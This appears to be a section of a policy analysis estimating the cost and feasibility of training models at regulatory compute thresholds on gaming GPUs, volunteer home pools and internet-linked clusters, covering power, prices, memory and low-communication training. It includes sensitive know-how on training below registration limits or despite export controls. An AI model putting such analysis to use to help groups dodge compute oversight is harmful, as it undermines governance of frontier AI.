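A group of hobbyists without competitors could ignore the limit and accept an outdated model, but it would also have to deal with more breakdowns. Sevilla and colleagues mention that Meta, while training its OPT language model on 128 machines, couldn't keep the run going for more than a day or two before a failure needed someone's attention. For a group that wants a competitive model, the longest sensible run is about a year, which only halves the base-case count, to 5,500 cards.

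### Electricity

An RTX 4090 has a rated power of 450 watts. The processor, memory, fans and power supply of the computer around it might add another 150 watts, for a total of 600 watts (0.6 kW). The 48 million card-hours needed to reach 10^25 FLOP would use about 29 GWh of electricity, and the 11,100 machines would draw 6.7 MW while running.

Electricity prices vary a lot between countries and customers, so the bills below assume 10 cents per kWh for an industrial customer and 20 cents for a household. Each extra cent per kWh adds about $290,000 to the cost of 10^25 FLOP. At 30 cents, roughly what many European households pay, the electricity bill would be $8.7 million.

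| Threshold (FLOP) | Power | Energy over 180 days | Cost at 10 cents | Cost at 20 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 67 kW | 290 MWh | $29,000 | $58,000 |
| 10^24 | 670 kW | 2.9 GWh | $290,000 | $580,000 |
| 10^25 | 6.7 MW | 29 GWh | $2.9 million | $5.8 million |
| 10^26 | 67 MW | 290 GWh | $29 million | $58 million |

A single home running one card would use about 2,600 kWh over the 180 days. That would cost $520 (about $86 a month) at 20 cents per kWh, or $780 at 30 cents, which is noticeable for a hobby but affordable for many people. Running the card only eight hours a day would cut each home's bill to about $170 at the lower rate, but three times as many homes would be needed, so the total electricity cost would stay the same.

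Newer gaming cards don't save much electricity. A pool of RTX 5090s would need about 6.4 MW, and RTX 3090s would need about 13 MW, twice the base case. To reach 10^25 FLOP, the chips alone would use about 4.9 GWh with H100s at 40% utilisation, compared with 21.6 GWh with the RTX 4090s.

### Buying the cards

Card prices are unusually high at the end of 2026. NVIDIA's list price for the RTX 5090 is $1,999, but in mid-November the cheapest one that the American retailer Newegg sold directly cost $6,599.99, according to Infobae's *Una de las tarjetas gráficas más caras de Nvidia vuelve* (2026). The 8,800 cards needed for 10^25 FLOP would cost $58 million at that price and $17.5 million at the list price, excluding the computers to put them in.

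A few weeks earlier, the same 8,800 cards would have cost even more. TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5080 Super rumor suggests it's now delayed* (2026) quotes TechSpot's American price for the RTX 5090 in October as $9,400, which would have brought the total to $82 million. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which tracks the lowest in-stock price of each card in ten countries, found that graphics cards had become 35% more expensive in three months. The RTX 5090 has become cheaper since October, but graphics card prices rose another 6% on average across ten markets in November, according to TecnoAndroid's *RTX 5090 in calo, ma costa ancora il 236% in più* (2026).

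The main cause is a shortage of memory chips. AI data centres need high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make on the same silicon wafers as ordinary memory and sell at a higher profit. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (2026) reports that data centres will probably take about 70% of the world's 2026 supply of DRAM, the main type of computer memory. Three companies make roughly 90% of all DRAM, and all three expect long-term shortages even though they are building new factories. The head of Micron, one of the three, expects supply to be much tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026.

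AI companies also buy RTX 5090s for their servers, and the website PC Guide, cited by Infobae, attributes the card's rising price to this demand. NVIDIA has removed the card from its American store but denies a rumour that it has stopped production. One card manufacturer has complained that it can no longer place standing orders for the chip and its memory. Trying to buy 8,800 cards at once would probably push the price up further, so $58 million may be too low.

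Less powerful cards can provide the same amount of computation for less money. TechRadar gives a US price of $2,200 for an RTX 5080, so the 16,300 needed would cost $36 million. Used cards are cheaper still. BGR's *5 Nvidia GPUs That Are Still Worth Buying Used In 2026* (2026) puts a used RTX 3070 at $300 to $350, so the 45,200 needed would cost about $15 million. Roughly 27,000 RTX 3080 Ti cards, at about $550 each, would cost almost the same. But the 3070 and 3080 Ti have only 8 and 12 GB of memory, respectively, which makes them much harder to use for large models.

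The base case needs 11,100 RTX 4090s, which would cost $18 million at the card's original price of $1,599. Each additional $1,000 per card adds $11 million to the total. Used cards could cost more or less than the original price. Engadget's *Your old GPU could be worth more than you think* (2026) says that used cards with plenty of memory keep at least 40 to 60% of their value, and that some models now sell for more than they cost new.

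The buyer also keeps the cards after the run, so *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) counts only the value that the hardware loses during use, then adds electricity and 23% for networking equipment. If an RTX 5090 loses its value evenly over six years, 180 days of use costs about 8% of its price, or $4.8 million of the $58 million for the whole pool. But cards bought during a shortage may not lose value evenly. A buyer who paid $9,400 in October could have found the same model for about 30% less a month later.

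### Renting H100s instead

An H100 at 40% utilisation performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, nearly seven times as many as the base case's RTX 4090. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 7 million H100-hours, or 1,600 H100s running for 180 days.

In mid-October, customers of smaller cloud companies were paying an average of $2.74 per hour for an H100, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53. At these prices, 10^25 FLOP would cost $19 million to $25 million, including electricity. 10^23 FLOP would cost $190,000 to $250,000, and 10^26 FLOP would cost $190 million to $250 million.

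Renting also lets a developer shorten training without raising the cost. At a fixed hourly price, 9,700 H100s for 30 days cost about the same as 1,600 for 180 days, so a developer can wait for better methods and then finish quickly. Sevilla and colleagues note that this gives renters a strong incentive to train for a short time on many chips. However, a single provider may not have 9,700 chips available.

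People rent out gaming cards too. overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* collects daily prices from two online marketplaces, RunPod and Vast.ai. On 14 November, a typical RTX 5090 cost 67 cents per hour and a typical RTX 3090 cost 20 cents. At 35% utilisation, reaching 10^25 FLOP would cost about $25 million with rented 5090s and $22 million with rented 3090s, close to the cost with H100s. The market seems to price all three chips roughly by how much arithmetic they do, so gaming cards are no obvious bargain. The site listed only 39 offers for the 5090 and 30 for the 3090, so nobody could rent thousands of them there at the typical price.

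The table compares the options for reaching 10^25 FLOP in 180 days. The electricity cost for bought cards is based on the industrial rate of 10 cents per kWh and includes an extra 150 watts per card for the rest of the computer.

| Option | Chips | Hardware or rent | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy RTX 5090s at list price | 8,800 | $17.5 million | $2.7 million |
| Buy RTX 5090s at Newegg's November price | 8,800 | $58 million | $2.7 million |
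| Buy RTX 5080s at the October price | 16,300 | $36 million | $3.6 million |
| Buy used RTX 3070s | 45,200 | $14–16 million | $7.2 million |
| Rent RTX 5090s | 8,800 | $25 million | Included |
| Rent RTX 3090s | 25,800 | $22 million | Included |
| Rent H100s | 1,600 | $19–25 million | Included |
| Use RTX 4090s that volunteers already own | 11,100 | None | $5.8 million at 20 cents |

The cost of reaching a threshold doesn't always fall over time. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated that 10^25 FLOP would cost $6.9 million on rented H100s and 10^26 would cost $69 million. He assumed 8-bit training at 40% utilisation and a rental price of $2 per hour. Adding 50% for bugs and other problems brought his totals to $10.4 million and $104 million.

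Most of the difference between Clark's $6.9 million and today's $19 million arises because he assumed 8-bit training, in which an H100 is twice as fast as in the 16-bit training assumed here. The rest comes from the higher rental price. With Clark's assumptions and a price of $2.74, 10^25 FLOP would now cost $9.5 million before the extra 50%. H100 rental prices rose by 35% between January and the autumn of 2026, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, even though chips normally become cheaper to rent as they age.

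Clark's allowance for problems would also apply to gaming cards. If a third of the work is wasted, the base case needs about 16,700 cards instead of 11,100. He used his estimates to argue that the European threshold would cover more companies than regulators expected, since many had already spent over $10 million on a training run.

### Who would choose gaming cards?

A company that can rent H100s has little reason to buy gaming cards at current prices. To match the cost of renting H100s at $2.74 per hour, a buyer who spent $58 million on RTX 5090s would have to resell them after 180 days for about 70% of the purchase price. That is possible while the shortage lasts, but the buyer would risk a fall in card prices and would have to house, connect and repair 8,800 cards.

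At list price, the cards and their electricity would cost about $20 million, roughly the same as renting H100s, and the buyer would still have the cards afterwards. The memory shortage has therefore made gaming cards less attractive, at least for anyone who has to buy them. If card prices return to normal and H100 rental prices stay high, buying could become the cheaper option.

Used cards already come close on cost. Buying and powering 45,200 used RTX 3070s would cost about $22 million, and the buyer would recover some of that by reselling them. But the buyer would have to find that many cards, mostly from private sellers, and run a large model on cards with 8 GB of memory each. Any savings would be small compared with the extra work.

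Gaming cards make more sense for people who already own them. A volunteer pool would spend $5.8 million on household electricity to reach 10^25 FLOP, less than a third of the cheapest H100 estimate. Each of the 11,100 members would pay about $520. This saving depends on owners lending their cards for free. If they charged the going rental rate, the pool would cost about as much as H100s and be less efficient.

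The pool's advantage matters less at the lower thresholds, where renting is affordable. A small company or a well-funded university group could reach 10^23 FLOP by renting 16 H100s for about $190,000, without recruiting 110 volunteers. At 10^26 FLOP, the pool could save well over $100 million, but the organiser would need 111,000 cards running continuously for six months.

Some groups can't get data-centre chips at any price, for instance because of export controls or a future treaty. For them, the comparison with H100 rents is irrelevant. If such a group bought new RTX 5090s at Newegg's November price, it would pay about $60 million for 10^25 FLOP and $600 million for 10^26, including electricity. Many companies and any government could afford $60 million, but reaching 10^26 would mean buying 88,000 cards in a market where a retailer's stock can sell out in days.

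## Can a model of that size be trained on cards with 24 or 32 GB of memory?

The 11,100 cards in the base case can perform 10^25 operations in six months only if the model fits into their memory. The model's size depends on how much text the developer trains it on. Under the formula C ≈ 6PD, a large model trained on little text can use the same compute as a small model trained on a lot of text.

### The model size each threshold implies

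For a fixed amount of compute, one split between parameters and training tokens gives the lowest prediction error. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models to find it, and concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate as compute increases. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test.

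Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, which became the usual rule of thumb. Putting D = 20P into the formula gives the model size for any amount of compute:

C = 6 × P × 20P = 120P²

P = √(C / 120)

At 10^25 FLOP, the rule gives about 290 billion parameters. The paper's own projections are close to this, at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP for 280 billion parameters and 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP for a trillion.

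One of the paper's three methods seemed to contradict the rule, because its formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from a published chart, refitted the formula and got about 20. The original figure was too high because the fitting program had stopped too early.

Developers often deliberately train a smaller model on more data than the rule calls for, because a smaller model is cheaper to run once it has users. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3 8B, trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. In Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, a table of openly released models, Qwen2.5-72B took 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP at about 250 tokens per parameter. Under the rule, a model trained with that much compute would have 255 billion parameters instead of 73 billion. The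 best ratio of tokens to parameters may also be higher than 20 for large runs. A comment on the forum LessWrong, *on ai scaling*, puts it at 37 for the data and compute of Llama 3.1 405B, which would reduce the 10^25 FLOP model to about 210 billion parameters.

All of this helps a group that is short of memory. For a given amount of compute, the number of parameters is inversely proportional to the square root of the tokens per parameter, so using ten times as many tokens per parameter makes the model about a third as large.

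Mixture-of-experts models, by contrast, need more memory for the same training compute. Each of their layers contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The compute depends on the parameters each token uses, but the memory has to hold all the parameters. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token and took 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Its total parameter count is four times that of a compute-optimal dense model trained with the same compute.

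### Sixteen bytes per parameter

Besides the parameters, a card has to store a gradient for each one and the data kept by the optimiser, the rule that uses gradients to update the parameters. The usual optimiser, Adam, keeps two running averages per parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square, and uses them to calculate the size of each update. *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) counts 4 bytes each for the parameter, the gradient and the two averages, or 16 bytes per parameter.

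Mixed-precision training, which does most of its arithmetic in 16 bits, also needs 16 bytes per parameter. The master copy of the parameter and the two averages stay in 32 bits because 16-bit rounding would erase small changes. Together these three values take up 12 bytes. A 16-bit working copy and a 16-bit gradient add 2 bytes each.

The table applies this to models that follow the 20-token rule. The last column repeats the base-case count for comparison.

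| Threshold (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Memory for one model copy | 24 GB cards to hold it | Cards to do the work in 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 9 billion | 0.18 trillion | 146 GB | 7 | 11 |
| 10^23 | 29 billion | 0.58 trillion | 460 GB | 20 | 110 |
| 10^24 | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.5 TB | 61 | 1,100 |
| 10^25 | 290 billion | 5.8 trillion | 4.6 TB | 193 | 11,100 |
| 10^26 | 910 billion | 18 trillion | 14.6 TB | 609 | 111,000 |

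One copy of the 10^25 model would need 145 cards with 32 GB each. Both counts exclude the memory needed for intermediate results, so the real numbers would be higher.

The base-case pool for 10^25 has about 266 TB of memory in total, enough for 57 copies of the model. At higher thresholds the pool can hold more copies, because a hundred times as much compute requires a hundred times as many cards but only ten times as much memory per copy. But no single card or ordinary computer can hold a whole copy, so the cards that share one must exchange data constantly.

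### What a single card can hold

An organiser could avoid that communication by giving each card a model that fits in its memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 24 GB card holds 1.5 billion parameters and a 32 GB card holds 2 billion. Training the smaller model takes 9 × 10^9 operations per token, so reaching 10^25 FLOP would require about 1.1 × 10^15 tokens, or 740,000 per parameter.

Nobody has published a training set close to that size. The Qwen2.5 models used up to 18 trillion tokens, according to Epoch AI, and the European Commission's example of a heavily trained small model used about 36 trillion. The organiser would have to repeat an 18-trillion-token collection about 60 times.

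Repetition can cause overfitting, where a model memorises its training text instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) tested this with only 200 million tokens and found that models trained with standard methods overfit after too many passes or with too many parameters. Much stronger weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero during training, fixed the problem. The largest models needed 30 times the usual amount.

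Those models were huge in relation to their data, though. A model with 1.5 billion parameters and 18 trillion different tokens has little capacity to memorise anything, so overfitting is probably a smaller danger for it. Its main limitation is its size, as the formula that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted shows:

Prediction error = 1.8172 + 482.01 / P^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

The constant is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The second term shrinks only when the model has more parameters, and the third only when it trains on more text. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the second term stays at 0.31 however long the training lasts. With 1.1 × 10^15 fresh tokens, the total error is 2.13. A compute-optimal run would reach the same error with about 10 billion parameters and 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1/900 of the compute.

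More text would hardly help. A single pass over 18 trillion tokens takes less than 2% of the 10^25 operations and brings the predicted error down to 2.16. Using the other 98% for further training would lower the error by only about another 0.02, even if every token were new.

Less extreme choices give much better results. The table applies the same formula to models of different sizes, each trained with 10^25 FLOP on text that never repeats.

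| Parameters | Tokens needed | Memory at 16 bytes per parameter | Compute-optimal run with the same error (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290 billion | 5.8 trillion | 4.6 TB | 10^25 |
| 120 billion | 14 trillion | 1.9 TB | 7 × 10^24 |
| 32 billion | 52 trillion | 512 GB | 2 × 10^24 |
| 14 billion | 120 trillion | 224 GB | 6 × 10^23 |
| 7 billion | 240 trillion | 112 GB | 2 × 10^23 |
| 1.5 billion | 1,100 trillion | 24 GB | 10^22 |

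These figures are rough because the formula comes from models with up to about 16 billion parameters, trained on up to about 500 billion tokens, and the table applies it far beyond that range. The general pattern is still useful. Cutting the model from 290 to 120 billion parameters more than halves the memory and reduces effective compute by about a quarter, but cutting it to 7 billion reduces effective compute by 98%.

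However, a model with 1.5 billion parameters would pass the lower European threshold of 10^23 FLOP after training on 11 trillion tokens, which is within the range of existing training sets.

### Ways to make a larger model fit

Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues reduced the 16 bytes per parameter to 7 by using shorter numbers, with 8 bits for each of Adam's averages, 16 for the gradient and 24 for the master copy. Rounding the averages to evenly spaced 8-bit values made training diverge, so their software first applies a function that spreads the values more evenly. They found no measurable loss of quality or speed in tests that included fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model. At 7 bytes per parameter, one copy of the 10^25 model takes 2 TB, or 85 cards of 24 GB, and each card holds 3.4 billion parameters. Discarding each gradient as soon as the optimiser has used it saves another 2 bytes per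 parameter, but this doesn't work when a card has to add up gradients over several small batches before each update, as cards with little memory often do.

**Recomputation.** Intermediate results can take more memory than the model. Luo and colleagues point out that Llama 3.1 8B produces 68 GB of them for a single text of 16,000 tokens. Storing only the input to each layer and recomputing the rest reduces this to about 4 GB but requires a third more arithmetic.

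Several cards can divide one copy of the model among themselves, which is called sharding. How much this slows training depends on what they divide. *Dissecting the Runtime Performance of the Training, Fine-tuning, and Inference* (2023) measured the speed of fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model by training only a small set of added parameters. RTX 4090s processed 4,119 tokens per second when they divided only the gradients and optimiser state, but 225 when they also divided the parameters, which requires far more communication. The RTX 4090s therefore slowed down by a factor of 18, compared with 5.5 for data-centre chips with faster connections. Newer software for gaming cards avoids most of this loss, either by using pipeline parallelism or by keeping the parameters in main memory.

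**Offloading.** An ordinary computer has more main memory than graphics memory, and main memory is cheaper to add, so offloading data to it makes room for much larger models. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train models of up to 120 billion parameters on a single H200, a data-centre chip, in a machine with 1.5 TB of main memory.

The loss of speed is moderate if the card has enough work to do while the next layer loads. In tests by Schultheis and Alistarh, a single RTX 4090 reached 81% utilisation on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 59% on one with 14 billion, the largest they could fit. A 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti reached 79% on a 7-billion-parameter model. It computes about a third as fast as a 4090 but has an equally fast connection to main memory, so it spends less of its time waiting.

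The requirement for main memory is harder to meet. The 7-billion-parameter model took 54 GB, near the limit of a high-end gaming computer, even after Schultheis and Alistarh shortened the master copy and both averages to 16 bits. Luo and colleagues kept all three in 32 bits and needed about 20 bytes per parameter, or at least 650 GB for a 32-billion-parameter model. At that rate, each copy of the 10^25 model would take 5.8 TB of main memory, and memory chips are in short supply.

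Disks are much cheaper, but moving data to and from a disk is about ten times slower again. Schultheis and Alistarh expect that computation could no longer hide the delay. Their tests don't include offloading to disk, so the size of the slowdown is unknown.

Offloading also works for mixture-of-experts models. In *OOM*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model that uses 3 billion parameters per token on four RTX 4090s, in a server with about 1 TB of main memory. It processed 11,600 tokens per second, or about 52 TFLOP/s per card (32% utilisation). This is close to the base case but only about half of what dense models achieve on similar machines. To reach that speed, the cards had to process over a million tokens between updates, so that each transfer of the experts could be used for many tokens.

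### A farm in one building

For cards in one building, limited memory raises the cost of training but doesn't prevent it at any of the thresholds. A farm of 11,100 cards could train 27 copies of the 10^25 model side by side, with 400 cards per copy, twice the minimum. With 8-bit optimiser states, each copy would need fewer cards. Owners could also install more main memory, as in the servers that Luo and colleagues used.

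Keeping so many slow cards busy is harder. In ordinary pipeline parallelism, a farm needs at least as many pieces of text in progress as it has cards. If each piece has 4,096 tokens, 11,100 cards would process 45 million tokens between updates, while Hoffmann and colleagues used 1.5 to 3 million for Chinchilla. Very large batches waste compute because averaging over more text barely improves each update beyond some point. Cutting texts into slices, as Sun and colleagues did on 64 cards, makes the pieces smaller. Even so, the base case's 35% utilisation is still an assumption for a farm of this size.

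### Small groups of cards at many sites

A site with eight RTX 4090s and 800 GB of main memory can hold a complete compute-optimal model for 10^23 FLOP. Luo and colleagues trained a slightly larger model, with 32 billion parameters, on a server with those specifications. Fourteen such sites would have enough cards to reach the threshold, and they would only need to send each other model updates.

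At 10^25 FLOP, the sites would need either a smaller model or more equipment. With a 32-billion-parameter model, about 1,400 sites could perform the operations, but they would need 52 trillion tokens, and the result would be only as good as a compute-optimal run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP. A 120-billion-parameter model would waste much less compute. At 7 bytes per parameter, each site would need 35 cards, not counting memory for intermediate results, or perhaps 1.5 TB of main memory if the method of Yuan and colleagues works as well on gaming cards as on an H200.

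The treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed would require registration above roughly 96 cards. 96 RTX 4090s have 2.3 TB of memory, just enough to hold a full copy of a 290-billion-parameter model at 7 bytes per parameter, with about 3 GB per card left for everything else. A limit on cluster size therefore doesn't by itself prevent unregistered sites from training models of this size, though it makes training them there very awkward.

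### Single cards in homes

A home computer with one gaming card and 64 GB of main memory can train a model of about 7 billion parameters. A model of that size is large enough for a 10^23 FLOP run, which would use 2.4 trillion tokens. Meta's training run for Llama 2 7B was similar, with 2 trillion tokens and 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. By the formula, the 10^23 FLOP run would match a compute-optimal run of about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, so training such a small model wastes about half of the compute.

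Homes could still perform 10^25 FLOP of training on a 7-billion-parameter model, but they would run out of training text long before the end. Even with enough text, the model would be no better than one from a compute-optimal run of 2 × 10^23 FLOP. To get the quality that normally comes with 10^25 FLOP, an organiser would have to split each copy of the model across about 190 homes if it stays on the cards at 16 bytes per parameter, or about 40 if every home also offloads to main memory. Those homes would have to exchange the results of each layer over the internet at every training step.

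## How much is lost when the cards are linked over the internet?

When cards train a model together, those sharing one copy of the model pass each other the results of every layer, and those holding separate copies combine their updates to the model. In *Decentralized Training Looms*, Long (2024) puts the speed of data-centre links at about 500 gigabits per second (Gbps). A typical home connection uploads at about 60 megabits per second (Mbps), according to Epoch AI, or about 8,000 times slower.

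In ordinary training with several copies, each copy processes its share of a batch, and all of them average their gradients before anyone starts the next step. Epoch AI worked out how long this would take over home connections for a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million takes about 235,000 updates. With 32-bit gradients, each update takes

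2 × 671 × 10^9 × 32 bits / (60 × 10^6 bits per second) ≈ 8 days

The factor of two covers sending the gradients and receiving the average. Communication would take about 5,000 years over the whole run, however fast the cards are. Keeping each update under ten minutes would limit the model to about 600 million parameters.

### Letting the copies train separately

Low-communication training reduces the number of updates that have to cross the network. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method. All copies of the model start from the same global parameters. Each copy takes perhaps 100 inner steps on its own data, using an ordinary optimiser and without contacting the others, then subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The copies average these differences. In the outer step, a second optimiser treats the average as a gradient and updates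 the global parameters, adding momentum from earlier outer steps. Every copy then continues from the new global parameters.

With 500 inner steps per outer step, the 5,000 years in Epoch AI's example become ten, which is still far too long. Even connections faster than most homes have would not be enough. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) simulated training a 405-billion-parameter model at several sites. To spend half their time computing, the sites would need 126.5 Gbps links with ordinary training, or 0.7 Gbps links with an outer step every 300 inner steps. Even 0.7 Gbps is about 12 times a home upload speed, although cards slower than the simulation assumes would need less bandwidth because they take longer to produce each update.

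Smaller updates have to close the remaining gap. Quantisation sends each number with fewer bits, for example 8 instead of 32. Sparsification sends only some of the numbers, often the largest. Both lose information, so each copy usually stores what it left out and adds it to a later update.

For the 290-billion-parameter model that suits a 10^25 FLOP run, a 32-bit update takes up about 1.2 TB, which is 43 hours of uploading at 60 Mbps. Suppose the software sends only 64 of every 4,096 values, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. The compression is then

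(4,096 × 32) / (64 × 14) ≈ 146

This 146-fold compression reduces the update to about 8 GB, which takes 18 minutes to upload. It would also cut the ten years in Epoch AI's example to less than a month. But compressing this much is aggressive. For larger runs, Epoch AI suggests using 4-bit numbers and sending a quarter of the values, which compresses the update about 32-fold and would take 81 minutes to upload.

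How much an 18-minute upload slows training depends on how much computing happens between updates. If each copy runs at a site with 193 RTX 4090s and one home-speed connection, and processes 500,000 tokens per inner step, 100 inner steps take 2.2 hours at base-case speed. If the cards stop while the update uploads, they are idle about 12% of the time. When the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, over the internet, its machines similarly alternated between about 38 minutes of computing and 7 minutes of synchronising.

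Downloading the combined update could take longer than uploading. Each copy sends a different set of values, so the average of 58 sparse updates has far more non-zero values than any one of them. Home connections usually download faster than they upload, which makes up for some of this.

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) describes a way to avoid most of the idle time. Different parts of the model's parameters are synchronised at different times, while the cards keep training. Epoch AI estimates that this method, combined with infrequent updates and 4-bit numbers, needs 100 times less bandwidth than ordinary training.

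The overlap can't be very long, because the averaged update is already out of date when it arrives. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports a recommended limit of five inner steps, and finds that overlap alone saves almost no time on slow connections. In the example above, five steps last about six and a half minutes, which is too short for the full 18-minute upload but long enough for a third of it. Dividing the parameters also seems to keep training stable. When *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* tested overlap on a 1.5-billion-parameter model without dividing the parameters, training diverged after 500 to 900 steps.

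If each copy is spread over 193 homes instead of kept at one site, each home uploads only its own slice of the update. With 146-fold compression, that slice is about 41 MB and takes less than six seconds to upload. Merging the copies then takes little time, and almost all of the difficulty is in the traffic between homes that share a copy.

### Splitting one copy across homes

In pipeline parallelism between homes, each home sends the next one a list of numbers for every token, and the list's length equals the model's width. We assume a width of 16,384, text sequences of 4,096 tokens, 16-bit numbers and 190 homes per copy of the model.

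Data to send: 4,096 × 16,384 × 16 bits ≈ 1.07 × 10^9 bits, or 18 seconds at 60 Mbps

Forward computation per home: 2 × 290 × 10^9 × 4,096 / 190 ≈ 1.25 × 10^13 FLOP, or 0.2 seconds

In the backward pass, each home does twice as much computing and sends back gradients of the same size. Over both passes, it uploads for 36 seconds for every 0.65 seconds of computing. Even if the card waited only for its own uploads, it would be busy less than 2% of the time, and reaching 10^25 FLOP in 180 days would take about 600,000 cards instead of 11,100.

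Larger models have a better ratio of computation to communication. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) bases its method on this effect, which Epoch AI calls the square-cube law. Doubling a model's width doubles the data that passes between layers but quadruples the arithmetic in each layer, because the main matrices grow in both directions. A card therefore has twice as much time to send each number. The paper combined this with compression to train a model with a billion parameters, reused across layers, on old data-centre chips with links slower than 200 Mbps. Long estimates the slowdown at roughly a factor of two.

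Memory limits remove much of this advantage on gaming cards. A 290-billion-parameter model with a width of 16,384 has about 90 layers, so each of the 190 homes holds only half a layer and has little to compute between transfers. If every home also used its main memory, 40 homes could hold a copy of the model, with more than two layers each. The forward computation would then take about one second per piece, but the transfer would still take 18 seconds.

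### Compressing the traffic between layers

Intermediate results are harder to compress than updates because an error in one layer affects every layer after it. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to compress them without losing information, by restricting the model itself. The researchers work at Pluralis Research, Long's company, which uses the method in what it calls Protocol Models.

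Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, which one home must send to the next. Ramasinghe and colleagues constrain the last matrix in each part of a layer so that its outputs are combinations of a small set of directions, which is the same throughout the model. The sum of these outputs is also a combination of those directions. With 164 directions in a model of width 16,384, a home can send 164 numbers per token and the next home can rebuild all 16,384.

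The total also includes the numbers that represent each token before the first layer, and these lose too much information when confined to a few directions. Ramasinghe and colleagues therefore split them into a fixed part, which every machine stores in advance, and a small trainable part that stays within those directions. The sender subtracts the fixed part and the receiver adds it back. The same method works for the gradients in the backward pass.

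They report up to 100-fold compression and say that models trained over 80 Mbps links learned as well as models trained over 100 Gbps links. In the example with 190 homes, 100-fold compression cuts each transfer from 18 seconds to 0.18 seconds, slightly less than the 0.2 seconds that forward computing takes. If the cards send one piece while computing the next, they could stay busy.

They would need a lot of text in progress at once, though. With a delay of 50 milliseconds per hop, a piece of text would take about three and a half minutes to pass through 190 homes and back. To keep every card working, each copy would need more than 300 pieces in progress at once, or 1.3 million tokens. The 58 copies together would need 77 million tokens, even more than the batches in Epoch AI's example.

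Pluralis has since tested the method in a public 40-day run (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026, *Agora*). Outside contributors helped to train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters split into seven stages. Per unit of rated chip speed, the pool processed 63% as many tokens as a comparable H100 cluster. The pool's overall utilisation was 24%. On the contributors' stages, the typical wait for a piece of text was 139 milliseconds, compared with 276 milliseconds of computing.

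This is the best evidence that pipeline parallelism works over the internet, but the contributors' machines were hardly typical of homes:

- Avraham and colleagues required at least 80 GB of main memory and 200 Mbps of download speed. The median machine had 504 GB and 703 Mbps, which suggests that many were servers.
- More than a fifth of the machines had L40S cards, which are made for data centres.
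- Pluralis ran the first and last stages itself, with 30% of the pool's rated speed, and also supplied some of the machines for the other stages.

Avraham and colleagues estimated that a contributor might have to send and receive up to 186 Mbps, three times a typical home upload speed. Bandwidth above the 200 Mbps minimum made no difference to how much work a machine did. Delay seemed to matter more, as machines with the slowest response times completed about 40% fewer pieces of work than those with the fastest. Some of that gap comes from the cards, because the machines with short delays were mostly L40S servers.

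The run also provides little evidence about how much the compression reduces the model's quality. Pluralis-8B learned almost as well as a reference model trained on a dedicated cluster, but the reference model had the same restriction on its layers. The restriction leaves Pluralis-8B with 8.6 billion trainable parameters, while an unrestricted model of the same shape would have about 12 billion. The claim that the restriction does no harm is based mainly on Pluralis's own smaller experiments.

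Bigger slices of the model would help here as well. Each contributor to Pluralis-8B held four layers. In the 190-home example, a card does about 38% as much computing for each number it sends as a Pluralis-8B contributor of equal speed did, even though the model is over 30 times as large. With 40 homes per copy, each slice is bigger, and a card does almost twice as much computing per number sent as that contributor did.

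### The loss of quality from separate copies

Copies of a model that train separately end up with different weights, and averaging them is not equivalent to training a single model on all the data. Douillard and colleagues reported that eight copies did as well as ordinary training. Charles and colleagues tested this more thoroughly, tuning both this method and ordinary training at seven model sizes from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They used 20 tokens per parameter and an outer step every 30 inner steps, then trained two larger models with settings predicted from the smaller ones. The table shows how much the prediction error changed compared with ordinary training.

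| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

Two copies can do better than ordinary training because the outer step itself helps slightly. Charles and colleagues found a small gain even with a single copy.

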